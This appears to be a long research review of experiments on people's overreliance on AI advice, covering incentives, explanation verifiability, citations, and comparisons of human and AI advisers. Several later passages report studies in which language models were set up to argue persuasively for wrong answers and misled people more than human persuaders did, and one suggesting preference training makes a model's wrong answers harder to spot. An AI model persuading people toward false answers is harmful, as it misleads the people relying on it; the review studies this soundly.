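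In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that rewards had a modest effect. They asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. When money was at stake, they gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

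In one experiment with 843 people, those who could consult the AI did so on an average of 5.27 of the six questions without stakes and 4.53 with stakes. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% without stakes to 16% with stakes, but people without the AI got 27–28% right. People who could consult the AI also said "I don't know" far less often, 8% of the time with stakes compared with 41% for people without it.

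This behavior is consistent with weighing costs and benefits, although it at first looks like deference that ignores them. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people who had the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100. Someone who really has a 74% chance of being right can expect to gain about 5 cents by answering, so answering was sensible given what they believed. Their mistake was to believe that the AI knew the answer. The cost-benefit account can predict what people will do with such a belief, but it doesn't explain where the belief comes from.

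Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In their third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, these incentives and feedback raised the rate at which they rejected its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People given the incentives and feedback also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

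The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. The treatment also didn't reduce the harm from bad advice. Everyone solved one puzzle without the chatbot. Compared with that puzzle, accuracy with a faulty chatbot was 12 points lower in the control group (30.7% against 42.4%) and 19 points lower in the group with incentives and feedback (45.5% against 64.2%). The group with incentives and feedback were better at solving the puzzles in general, which probably explains part of the increase in rejected advice.

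### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tried a different incentive, a bonus for working out the answer independently. They asked 180 people to classify distorted images in five minutes. Each image came with an AI's suggestion and its level of confidence, but no explanation. Participants could accept the suggestion with a click or move to another screen to choose from 16 categories.

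One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. A second earned £0.03, plus another £0.03 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 for solving it themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus for solving | Fixed bonus | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
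| The same, on images where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses led people to use the AI's suggestions much less, including when the suggestions would have helped. Many people also chose to "solve" an image and then submitted the AI's answer, which earned them the bonus without independent thinking. This gaming was most common with the fixed bonus. People do respond to incentives, but they do what earns the reward, even when that isn't the behavior the incentive was meant to encourage.

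The paper reports both differences in accuracy as highly significant, which seems to be a mistake. With 60 people in each group, standardized differences of about 0.1 give a t-value of roughly 0.5, not the 5 or 6 in the paper. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing, but there's no good evidence that the bonuses improved decisions.

### Time limits and selective checking

If people defer to save time, a time limit should make them defer more. Shaw and Nave tested this with 485 people, giving about half of them 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. People under the limit also opened the chat slightly less often, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%.

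This doesn't support the prediction, but consulting a chatbot also takes time, so the limit made both strategies harder. A better test would display the advice automatically and limit only the time for checking it. Doctors may face something like this in practice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations for individual patients and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been validated. With such evidence, they could judge when deferring was safe without checking each case.

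*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* recorded checking directly, unlike the maze studies. With one way of displaying the chatbot's uncertainty, people clicked on links in 20.4% of cases where the answer was wrong and 11.8% of cases where it was right. They also made about twice as many web searches when it was wrong (0.34 per case against 0.16). Without any display of uncertainty, people's checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

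This fits the account well, because people can use a sign of uncertainty to judge where a check is most likely to be useful. But even with the display, people did not open the links in about four fifths of the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

### When rational people check too little

If people weigh effort against reward, making advice better or easier to understand won't always improve their decisions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this with a model of a perfectly rational person who receives AI advice, knows how reliable it is, decides how much effort to put into gathering more information, and then acts.

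In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, and not treating is always worth 0. The patient has one of three conditions:

- a mild condition (30% likely), for which treatment is worth 1
- a condition that treatment makes worse (60% likely), for which treatment is worth −3
- a severe condition (10% likely), for which treatment is worth 3

Without AI, the doctor benefits from running some tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average, or 0.120 after subtracting 0.244 for the tests. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. When it reports a severe case, the doctor treats the patient. When it doesn't, the harmful case is twice as likely as the mild one, and further tests are no longer worthwhile, so the doctor doesn't treat. The decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 on average, with nothing to subtract for tests.

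The doctor is better off (0.300 compared with 0.120), but the decisions are 17.6% worse for patients, because the doctor no longer finds the mild cases that treatment would have helped. The AI made no mistakes and the doctor was not biased. The decisions get worse because the doctor bears the burden of testing, while much of the harm from a poor decision falls on the patient.

The model also shows that making AI advice easier to interpret can worsen decisions if it leads people to stop gathering their own information. This can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world. In a standard version of the model, it also can't happen when every correct answer is worth the same, as in the maze task. If AI advice makes people less accurate overall on tasks like that, the likely cause is a mistaken belief about the AI rather than a rational choice to save effort.

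*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task themselves, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and whose choices depend partly on what others do. Making verification easier did not by itself prevent widespread overreliance, because people still copied others who accepted answers unchecked. Making verification visible to others worked better. These are qualitative results from a simulation, but they suggest that an account based only on individual effort and reward may leave out an important social influence in workplaces.

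### Is effort avoidance a rival or another shortcut?

Vasconcelos and colleagues present their account as an alternative to theories based on cognitive bias, but it relies on people's dislike of effort, as one of those theories does. They also say people subconsciously weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and a quick subconscious judgement that something isn't worth checking is hard to distinguish from a mental shortcut.

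They add the claim that deference responds to circumstances. The maze studies support this claim, but the weak version of the heuristic account also predicts less deference when more is at stake. We therefore can't tell from the effect of the $0.50 bonus whether people followed a shortcut when the bonus was $0.01.

The two accounts differ more clearly on explanations that don't make checking easier. The cost-benefit account could explain why such explanations often made no difference, although Vasconcelos and colleagues claim only that it may explain some of these results. On its own, the cost-benefit account doesn't explain why explanations sometimes increased acceptance of wrong advice, as they did on the law-school questions, or why more people trusted the nutrition app when it gave empty explanations.

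The cost-benefit account is consistent with these results if explanations change how accurate people think the AI is. In the worked example, someone who believes that the AI is right 80% of the time will put up to 1.5 points of effort into checking its answer to a 10-point question. If an explanation makes the AI look competent and raises that belief to 90%, the limit falls to 0.5 and many checks no longer seem worthwhile. The person still weighs effort against benefit, but uses a mental shortcut to estimate the AI's accuracy.

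If that is right, the accounts describe different parts of the same decision. Researchers could test this by asking people how accurate they think the AI is after seeing an empty explanation, a real one or none. If empty explanations raise overreliance without changing these estimates, the shortcut must work in some other way. Participants in the maze studies estimated the AI's accuracy in a questionnaire, so some of the data for a first test may already exist.

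## Whether an explanation lets people check the answer

People who are willing to check AI advice still need something to check it against. In a theory published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's recommendation.

On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation is useful only if the reader can confirm the answer with it, so an invented reason can help, while a perfectly accurate account of the AI's workings, such as the numerical weights of a large model, may not.

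### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a person is asked whether a maze has a route to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person has to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether it hits a wall. People who do this can outperform both the AI and themselves working alone, because they accept the routes that work and search only when one fails. This is possible even if the AI is less accurate than they are.

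Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't make the AI's answer quicker to check in the same way, because the person still has to read the rest of the review, as they would without the AI.

Fok and Weld compare the maze to what computer scientists call NP-complete problems. These can take an extremely long time to solve, but a proposed solution, known as a certificate, is quick to check. One such problem is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

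A colouring that works proves that the answer is "yes", but one that fails doesn't prove that the answer is "no", just as a route that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way through. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve a maze easily.

Small changes to the question can also make an explanation useless. If the task is to find the closest of three exits, a route to the recommended exit doesn't show that the answer is right, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to all three. They also expect that a route missing its last tenth would still help in the original task, because it would save most of the work. So verifiability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the question as well as the kind of explanation.

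### When an explanation can't settle the question

An AI can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer, as it does with the film review. A reason can also be so bad that it exposes the mistake, for instance when a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld believe such cases are rare.

An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices the bad reason may then reject the answer. Even someone who realizes the answer could still be right has learned only that the explanation doesn't help, so they still have to solve the problem themselves.

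Some outcomes remain uncertain however well the AI explains its recommendation. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one will repay and the other will default. The AI makes the same recommendation for both, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other. From the files, a loan officer can check whether the recommendation is reasonable given the odds of repayment, but not whether it is correct for either applicant.

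People also need enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer. Almost everyone knows that a route can't cross a wall, but few people know what a tumour looks like on a scan. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, 38% of participants said they always verified the output and about half said they did so selectively. When people didn't verify it, this usually seemed to be because they lacked expertise.

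Checking often means trusting someone else. A sentence in a biographical article confirms that Einstein was born in Ulm only if the reader trusts the article. When Warren and colleagues showed people evidence for an AI's verdicts without naming the source, participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the evidence. Some took statistics as a sign that the source was respectable.

### The table of 29 results

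To support their theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies of AI advice, each for one task and one kind of explanation. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether it led to complementary performance.

| | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
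| Explanation does not enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes were a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, the maze studies and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive AI help. Most of the 21 failures involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and 17 of them used feature importance.

In the three unclear cases, people achieved complementary performance with explanations, but they also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Two of these cases come from Bansal and colleagues' experiment on reviews and law-school questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a reanalysis of that experiment, found that people working with the AI were less accurate than people working alone on all 23 items the AI got wrong, so their overall gain came entirely from the items it got right. The reanalysis also found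 that their advantage over both people alone and the AI alone would extend to other reviews but not to other law-school questions.

Fok and Weld don't describe how they decided which explanations enabled verification, or report that anyone made these judgements without knowing the results. If someone had judged the explanations blind, the table would be very strong evidence, because five "enables verification" labels placed at random would match the five successes exactly about once in 119,000 attempts.

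Some of the judgements are debatable. They classified the written explanations for law-school questions as not enabling verification, although each question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument. Cohen and colleagues later found that a language model's explanations of such questions helped people catch more of its mistakes. The maze studies have only one entry, for highlighted routes. The same paper also tested written directions, which let people trace the AI's path too but did not reduce overreliance. The two Wikipedia studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues abandoned, which highlighted the text containing the AI's answer, are missing.

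A defender could argue that the written directions and the Wikipedia highlights failed because checking the answer still took too much work, which Fok and Weld say an explanation has to reduce. Like the effort account, this argument needs a measure of that work taken before the results are known.

All five successes also involved questions with a definite answer that people could work out or look up, so we can't tell from the table whether the explanations succeeded because they let people check the answer or because the tasks were suitable for some other reason.

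More recent results are also hard to classify. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports preregistered experiments in factory inspection and medicine. People made better decisions on most of the planned measures when the same kind of AI advice came with explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve the detection of disease. The result supports the theory if the explanations showed inspectors where to look for a visible defect, since that probably made checking easier, but counts against it if they only reported what had influenced the AI.

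### Measuring verifiability separately

A fair test would measure an explanation's verifiability before anyone knew whether the explanation improved decisions. Researchers could show one group a mix of right and wrong recommendations, some with explanations and some without, and ask only whether each recommendation was right. Each explanation's score would be the difference in accuracy with and without it. The researchers could then use the scores to predict how well a second group would make real decisions with the AI.

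Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, developed a score of this kind for the reasons language models give. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a judge can tell without seeing the reasons. They then measure how often a judge who sees the reasons reaches the correct verdict in each group, and average the four rates. A judge who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

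Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have among the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. The stage of training that teaches a model to write responses people prefer also seemed to make errors harder to detect, and the researchers suggest this is because it makes the reasons for wrong answers more fluent. If this holds for people as well, improvements in AI won't automatically make its explanations easier to check.

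Other language models assigned most of these scores, and they agreed only moderately with human judges. In the human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to math problems correctly 83.6% of the time without the model's reasons and 80.9% of the time with them. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether a higher score leads to better decisions.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) related such a score to performance, but for teams of AI models. A panel of ten models tried to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning on eight sets of problems. The better the panel did on a set, the more the teams tended to improve on their strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90). With only eight sets, some other difference between the sets could explain the correlation. Still, Fok and Weld's table lacks this kind of measurement.

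### Experiments that make checking easier or harder

Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed how easily people can check the answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems. Some people saw the reasoning as ordinary text, and others saw the same reasoning in an interactive format.

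People detected errors 73.5% of the time when they read plain text, 80.6% when they could step through highlighted text, 82.5% when the solution looked like a computer program and 85.6% when it was a diagram. They also worked slightly faster with the interactive versions. Changing only the presentation can therefore help people find more errors. However, participants were asked only to look for mistakes, and nine tenths of the solutions in the pool contained one, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would bother to check in ordinary use.

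In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could see the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third could read a language model's explanation. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the first two rows.

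| | Full article | Three passages | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judged the answer correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted wrong answers (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Accepted right answers (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The explanation roughly doubled or tripled overreliance, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who read explanations accepted almost every right answer, which made up for many of the mistakes they missed. People who saw passages rejected more of the right answers, perhaps because the passages sometimes left out the evidence they needed.

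These results fit the theory, since the articles and passages let people check the answers and the explanation mostly did not. They are weaker evidence of a bias, because people who believed they were getting a second opinion had good reason to trust it. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer.

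In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a language model's response, which was wrong half the time. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The sources were generally accurate even when the response was wrong.

| Share who agreed with the AI | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
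|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as the theory predicts.

But most participants never opened a source (189 of 308). When the AI was wrong, people got the answer right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had none. Opening a source may therefore have helped, although most people who opened one still gave the wrong answer. People who left their sources unopened also did slightly better than people without any, so sources may have an effect that doesn't depend on reading them. Because participants chose whether to open a source, these comparisons are less reliable than the main result.

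A few of the explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Contradictions like this reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83.3% to 69.7%. People can use a visible flaw in an explanation to catch a mistake, but more than two thirds of the time they missed the flaw or accepted the answer anyway.

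People check much more often when the evidence is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents in the interface instead of linking to them. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Participants used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time when they got no real explanation, 39.5% when the explanation covered the verdict and 32.1% when it covered the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not significant, so there is little sign that explanations increased overreliance much when people could easily read the evidence.

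### Citations that nobody opens

A source can also reassure people who don't use it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, while others got citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking, so people may have read a source for even fewer answers.

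A random citation that nobody looks at is very similar to an empty explanation, so this result supports the weak version of the heuristic account. But it concerns trust, rather than the acceptance of wrong answers. Trusting a cited answer without opening the citation can also be reasonable, because an adviser who invites a check usually has more to lose by being wrong. That inference fails when a system can attach citations to any answer.

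It is therefore important to record whether people check an answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their summary table examined reliance, but only six examined verification. They suggest that sources reduce the effort of checking, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

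### When it is reasonable not to check

Whether unchecked deference is a mistake depends partly on how researchers grade it. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded, people should accept advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Fok and Weld object that people can't know whether they met this standard until they learn the outcome. With the two identical loan applicants, the officer would have to accept one recommendation and reject the other without any way to tell the applicants apart.

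They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should defer when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring is appropriate even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case.

Fok and Weld give another example to show that outcome-graded scores say little about the quality of decisions. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, while their AI is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognise perfectly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise rely on their own judgement, so their expected accuracy is:

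- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Avery and Blake both have nearly perfect reliance scores, although Avery makes far fewer mistakes. This is a good reason not to use the score to measure overall performance, but a weaker reason not to use it to measure reliance. They use the AI equally well and differ only in their own ability.

The strategy-graded standard also has to specify what the person knows. Someone who knows only the AI's overall record can compare it with their own, but will do no better than the more accurate of the two. To do better, they need to know when the AI tends to fail. An experienced photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure in most conditions but overrides it in snow. If an AI rarely gives false positives, a doctor might accept its positive diagnoses and scrutinise its negative ones.

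Checking can make decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a person who rejects its recommendation is then right 60% of the time. Rejecting a right recommendation lowers the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, and rejecting a wrong one raises it by 60. Since right recommendations are nine times as common, checking improves accuracy only if the person is more than six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one (0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6) = 6). People may easily meet that threshold when they can see that a recommended route crosses a wall, but probably not when the explanation is a list of influential features.

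Deferring without checking is reasonable when the AI has a good record on similar cases and the person has no easy, reliable way to find its mistakes. These conditions may be common. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI outperformed people by an average of 19 percentage points across the sets of questions tested. But participants in experiments often don't know how accurate the AI is. In the study of explanations and sources, participants weren't told that the AI was right half the time.

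Reasonable deference can also result from a bias. A person who accepts advice because a chart looks impressive will meet the strategy-graded standard whenever the AI is better than they are. Researchers could distinguish this bias from reasoning about accuracy by varying the AI's track record and checking whether people defer less to a worse adviser. People who are reasoning about accuracy should respond to the track record and be little affected by an empty explanation.

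### How the theory applies to advice between people

Verifiability is essentially the same as demonstrability, the property of a correct answer that lets a group recognise and accept it through discussion. Fok and Weld argue that a person and an AI are in a similar position to such a group when the AI's explanation lets the person recognise a correct answer.

This suggests an answer to the critics' question of why explanations seem to help when they come from people but not when they come from machines. The best evidence that human explanations help comes from logic and arithmetic problems, where listeners can test an argument. Experiments on AI advice have more often asked people to predict things like income or crime, with explanations that listed influential features. The results could therefore differ even if people treated human and machine advisers the same way.

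Evidence from both AI and human advisers fits this answer. When an AI highlighted a route through a difficult maze, it helped people reject wrong exits. Human explanations did not help listeners tell right answers from wrong ones on the financial question about call options, which most people would lack the knowledge to check.

The parallel has limits. Fok and Weld describe loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as judgmental tasks, like choosing between paintings, but whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact that the loan officer can't yet know. Group members can also question one another, while most AI explanations in these experiments were fixed. Two of the five successes in the table involved interactive help, and the benefit may have come partly from the interaction.

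Verifiability also doesn't explain all of the benefit of human advice. On the financial questions, listeners seem to have relied mainly on how detailed an explanation was, which is a useful sign that an answer is right but doesn't let them check it. The theory therefore explains when people can catch an adviser's mistakes more convincingly than it explains why they accept good advice. It also predicts that a reason people can check will help them equally whether they think it came from a person or a machine.

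## The same advice and reasons from a person and from a machine

To find out whether people treat human and machine advisers alike, researchers need to compare them in the same experiment, because the studies of human arguments and the studies of AI explanations differ in much more than the source of the advice.

| | Human reasons | AI explanations | Could this explain why human reasons seem to help more? |
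|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Often a puzzle with a provable answer | Often a prediction, or a judgement about a text or image | Yes, because people can check an argument about a puzzle |
| Form of the reasons | An argument for the answer | Often highlighted words or influential features | Yes, because these rarely show whether the answer is right |
| First answer | Almost always required | Required in many experiments, but not in those on mazes or law-school questions | Partly: people with their own answer resist bad advice, but also good advice |
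| Disagreement | Usually obvious | Obvious only to people who have formed a view | Partly, because disagreement prompts people to recheck |
| Chance to reply | In discussions, but not with written arguments | Rare | Partly, because a partner can answer objections |
| What counts as a failure | Giving up a right answer | Often, any agreement with wrong advice | Yes, because people would have made some of those mistakes alone |

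The most likely explanations are the task and the form of the reasons, in line with the verifiability theory. Human authorship is a less likely explanation, because human-written arguments also misled people in the law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

How an argument is presented may also matter when the source stays the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, arguing for opposite answers, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

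The debate group started lower, which makes this comparison less decisive. If the groups had 92 and 80 people, which would fit the percentages, the 9-point difference between their final scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Still, people who disagree with a partner can also compare the partner's reasons with their own, whereas an AI's explanation usually supports only one answer.

### Changing only the label

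The simplest way to isolate the effect of the source is to give everyone the same advice and change only who it is said to come from. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a diagnosis suggested by human experts. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

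Wrong advice made physicians much less accurate, and labeling the advice as AI or human made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but they followed it just as much, so ratings alone are a poor guide to how much people rely on advice. The experiment didn't vary explanations.

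*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in hiring. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human-resources employees compared résumés with a list of criteria to decide which applicants were suitable. A quarter of the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, students made the right decision 68% of the time without advice, 73% with correct advice and 58% with wrong advice.

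Those students did slightly better when they thought the advice came from a colleague rather than an AI (70% against 67%), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for factors such as attitudes to AI. Human-resources employees did slightly better when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI (68% against 67%).

The other three experiments added explanations to the AI's advice, either by highlighting words in the résumé or by charting how well the applicant met each criterion. Average accuracy rose by less than two percentage points each time, and the explanations didn't reduce overreliance. This is some evidence against the verifiability theory, because participants had everything they needed to check the advice. But the charts didn't show where to find the evidence in a two-page résumé, so they may not have made checking much easier. No group saw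 a colleague's advice with an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the source changes an explanation's effect.

Labelling advice as coming from an AI or a person can change how far people move towards it. In *Whose Advice Counts More*, Mesbah, Tauchert and Buxmann had people estimate the number of sweets in a box from the sound of someone shaking it. Participants gave AI-labelled advice more weight than human-labelled advice when it was within three sweets of their own estimate, but equal weight when it was at least seven away. They received no explanation with the advice, and the experiment measured only how much they used it.

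### Changing the label and the explanation

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, came closer to the comparison the critics need. They gave 223 physicians X-ray advice with the same two labels. On half of the images, arrows pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on.

Physicians agreed with the advice more often when they saw arrows. Agreement rose by 5.7 percentage points among those who weren't radiologists, and by a smaller, statistically non-significant amount among radiologists. According to the paper's estimates, arrows multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.3 when the advice carried the radiologist's name and by about 1.3 when it carried the AI's. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139). If people were especially easily reassured by a machine's explanations, one would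 expect arrows to have the larger effect when the advice carried the AI's name.

But all of the advice was right, so the higher diagnostic accuracy the paper reports shows only that the arrows made participants more likely to follow the advice. Arrows pointing to a harmless shadow might have increased agreement with wrong advice just as much.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each person first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

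| Share who said pushing was right | Advice only | Advice and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor recommended pushing | 78% | 75% |
| ChatGPT recommended pushing | 77% | 70% |
| Moral advisor recommended not pushing | 19% | 18% |
| ChatGPT recommended not pushing | 23% | 27% |

The advice had a very large effect, but adding an argument made no significant difference for either source. This is good evidence against the claim that reasons always make people more likely to follow advice. Among people who followed the advice, those who had read an argument found the advice more plausible on average, which is another case where ratings and behaviour didn't match. But the dilemma has no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether arguments help people reject bad advice.

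Outside such experiments, people may also choose whether to read an explanation. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes a study of 363 business students by Tracy Jenkin, Anton Ovchinnikov and colleagues. The students set a rental price, received a recommendation from a human or AI adviser, and could ask for the reasons. Only about half asked, and they asked the AI less often than the person. Many of those who asked still kept their original price.

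The students were somewhat more likely to follow the AI. The researchers suggest that people consider AI more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they would understand. If so, people may check a machine's reasons less often than a person's, even if they judge both the same way when they read them. All the recommendations would have increased expected revenue, so the study couldn't test whether explanations help people spot bad advice.

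Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, gave people sales forecasts from a product manager and from an algorithm. In the second of two experiments, people gave the algorithm's forecasts more weight when told how it worked, but only up to a certain amount of detail. The experiment again measured how much people used the advice, and a description of the algorithm's general method can't show whether a particular forecast is right. Pinzger also didn't vary how much the product manager explained.

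### Arguments written by people and by language models

*Let Me Explain* (Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues, 2019) compared people's short written explanations of their film recommendations with a system's explanations based on similar films. Participants rated the human explanations higher, and they trusted a source more when they thought its explanations were good. Because the explanations differed as well as their source, participants might have rated the system just as highly if it had offered the same texts.

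Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the writing style and the source label separately. They wrote each piece of advice in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum, but kept the facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation the same. Some of the 285 participants saw a label that matched the style, some saw a false one and some saw none.

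Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures. Adding correct labels made little further difference, although people rated AI-style advice higher when it was labelled as human. None of the advice was wrong, and participants only rated it and said whether they would follow it. Still, the result suggests that people may prefer human explanations largely because of how humans write.

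Two experiments allow a better comparison because their questions had right and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts, while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and quiz takers for answering correctly. People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly.

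| Quiz takers' accuracy | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Average of the two | 70.2% | 68.8% |

Human and machine persuaders both raised accuracy when they argued for the right answer and lowered it when they argued for the wrong one. If honest and deceptive persuasion had been equally common, neither kind of persuader would have helped on average. The only advantage of human persuaders was that they misled people less often than machines did.

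Claude also wrote much longer arguments, averaging 70 words per question to the human persuaders' 14, so many of the human explanations must have been very thin. It used more words of complete certainty too, such as "totally", and in the researchers' statistical analysis this partly accounted for its greater influence. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, showed a similar pattern. Participants' accuracy was 8.3 points higher than that of people working alone when the model argued for right answers, and 17.5 points lower when it argued for wrong ones.

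*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisers with OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. They learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was correct about half the time.

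| Last question | Human adviser | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the adviser's right answer | 65% | 78% |
| Switched to the adviser's wrong answer | 33% | 63% |
| Accuracy after the discussion, from about 50% before (estimate) | 66% | 58% |

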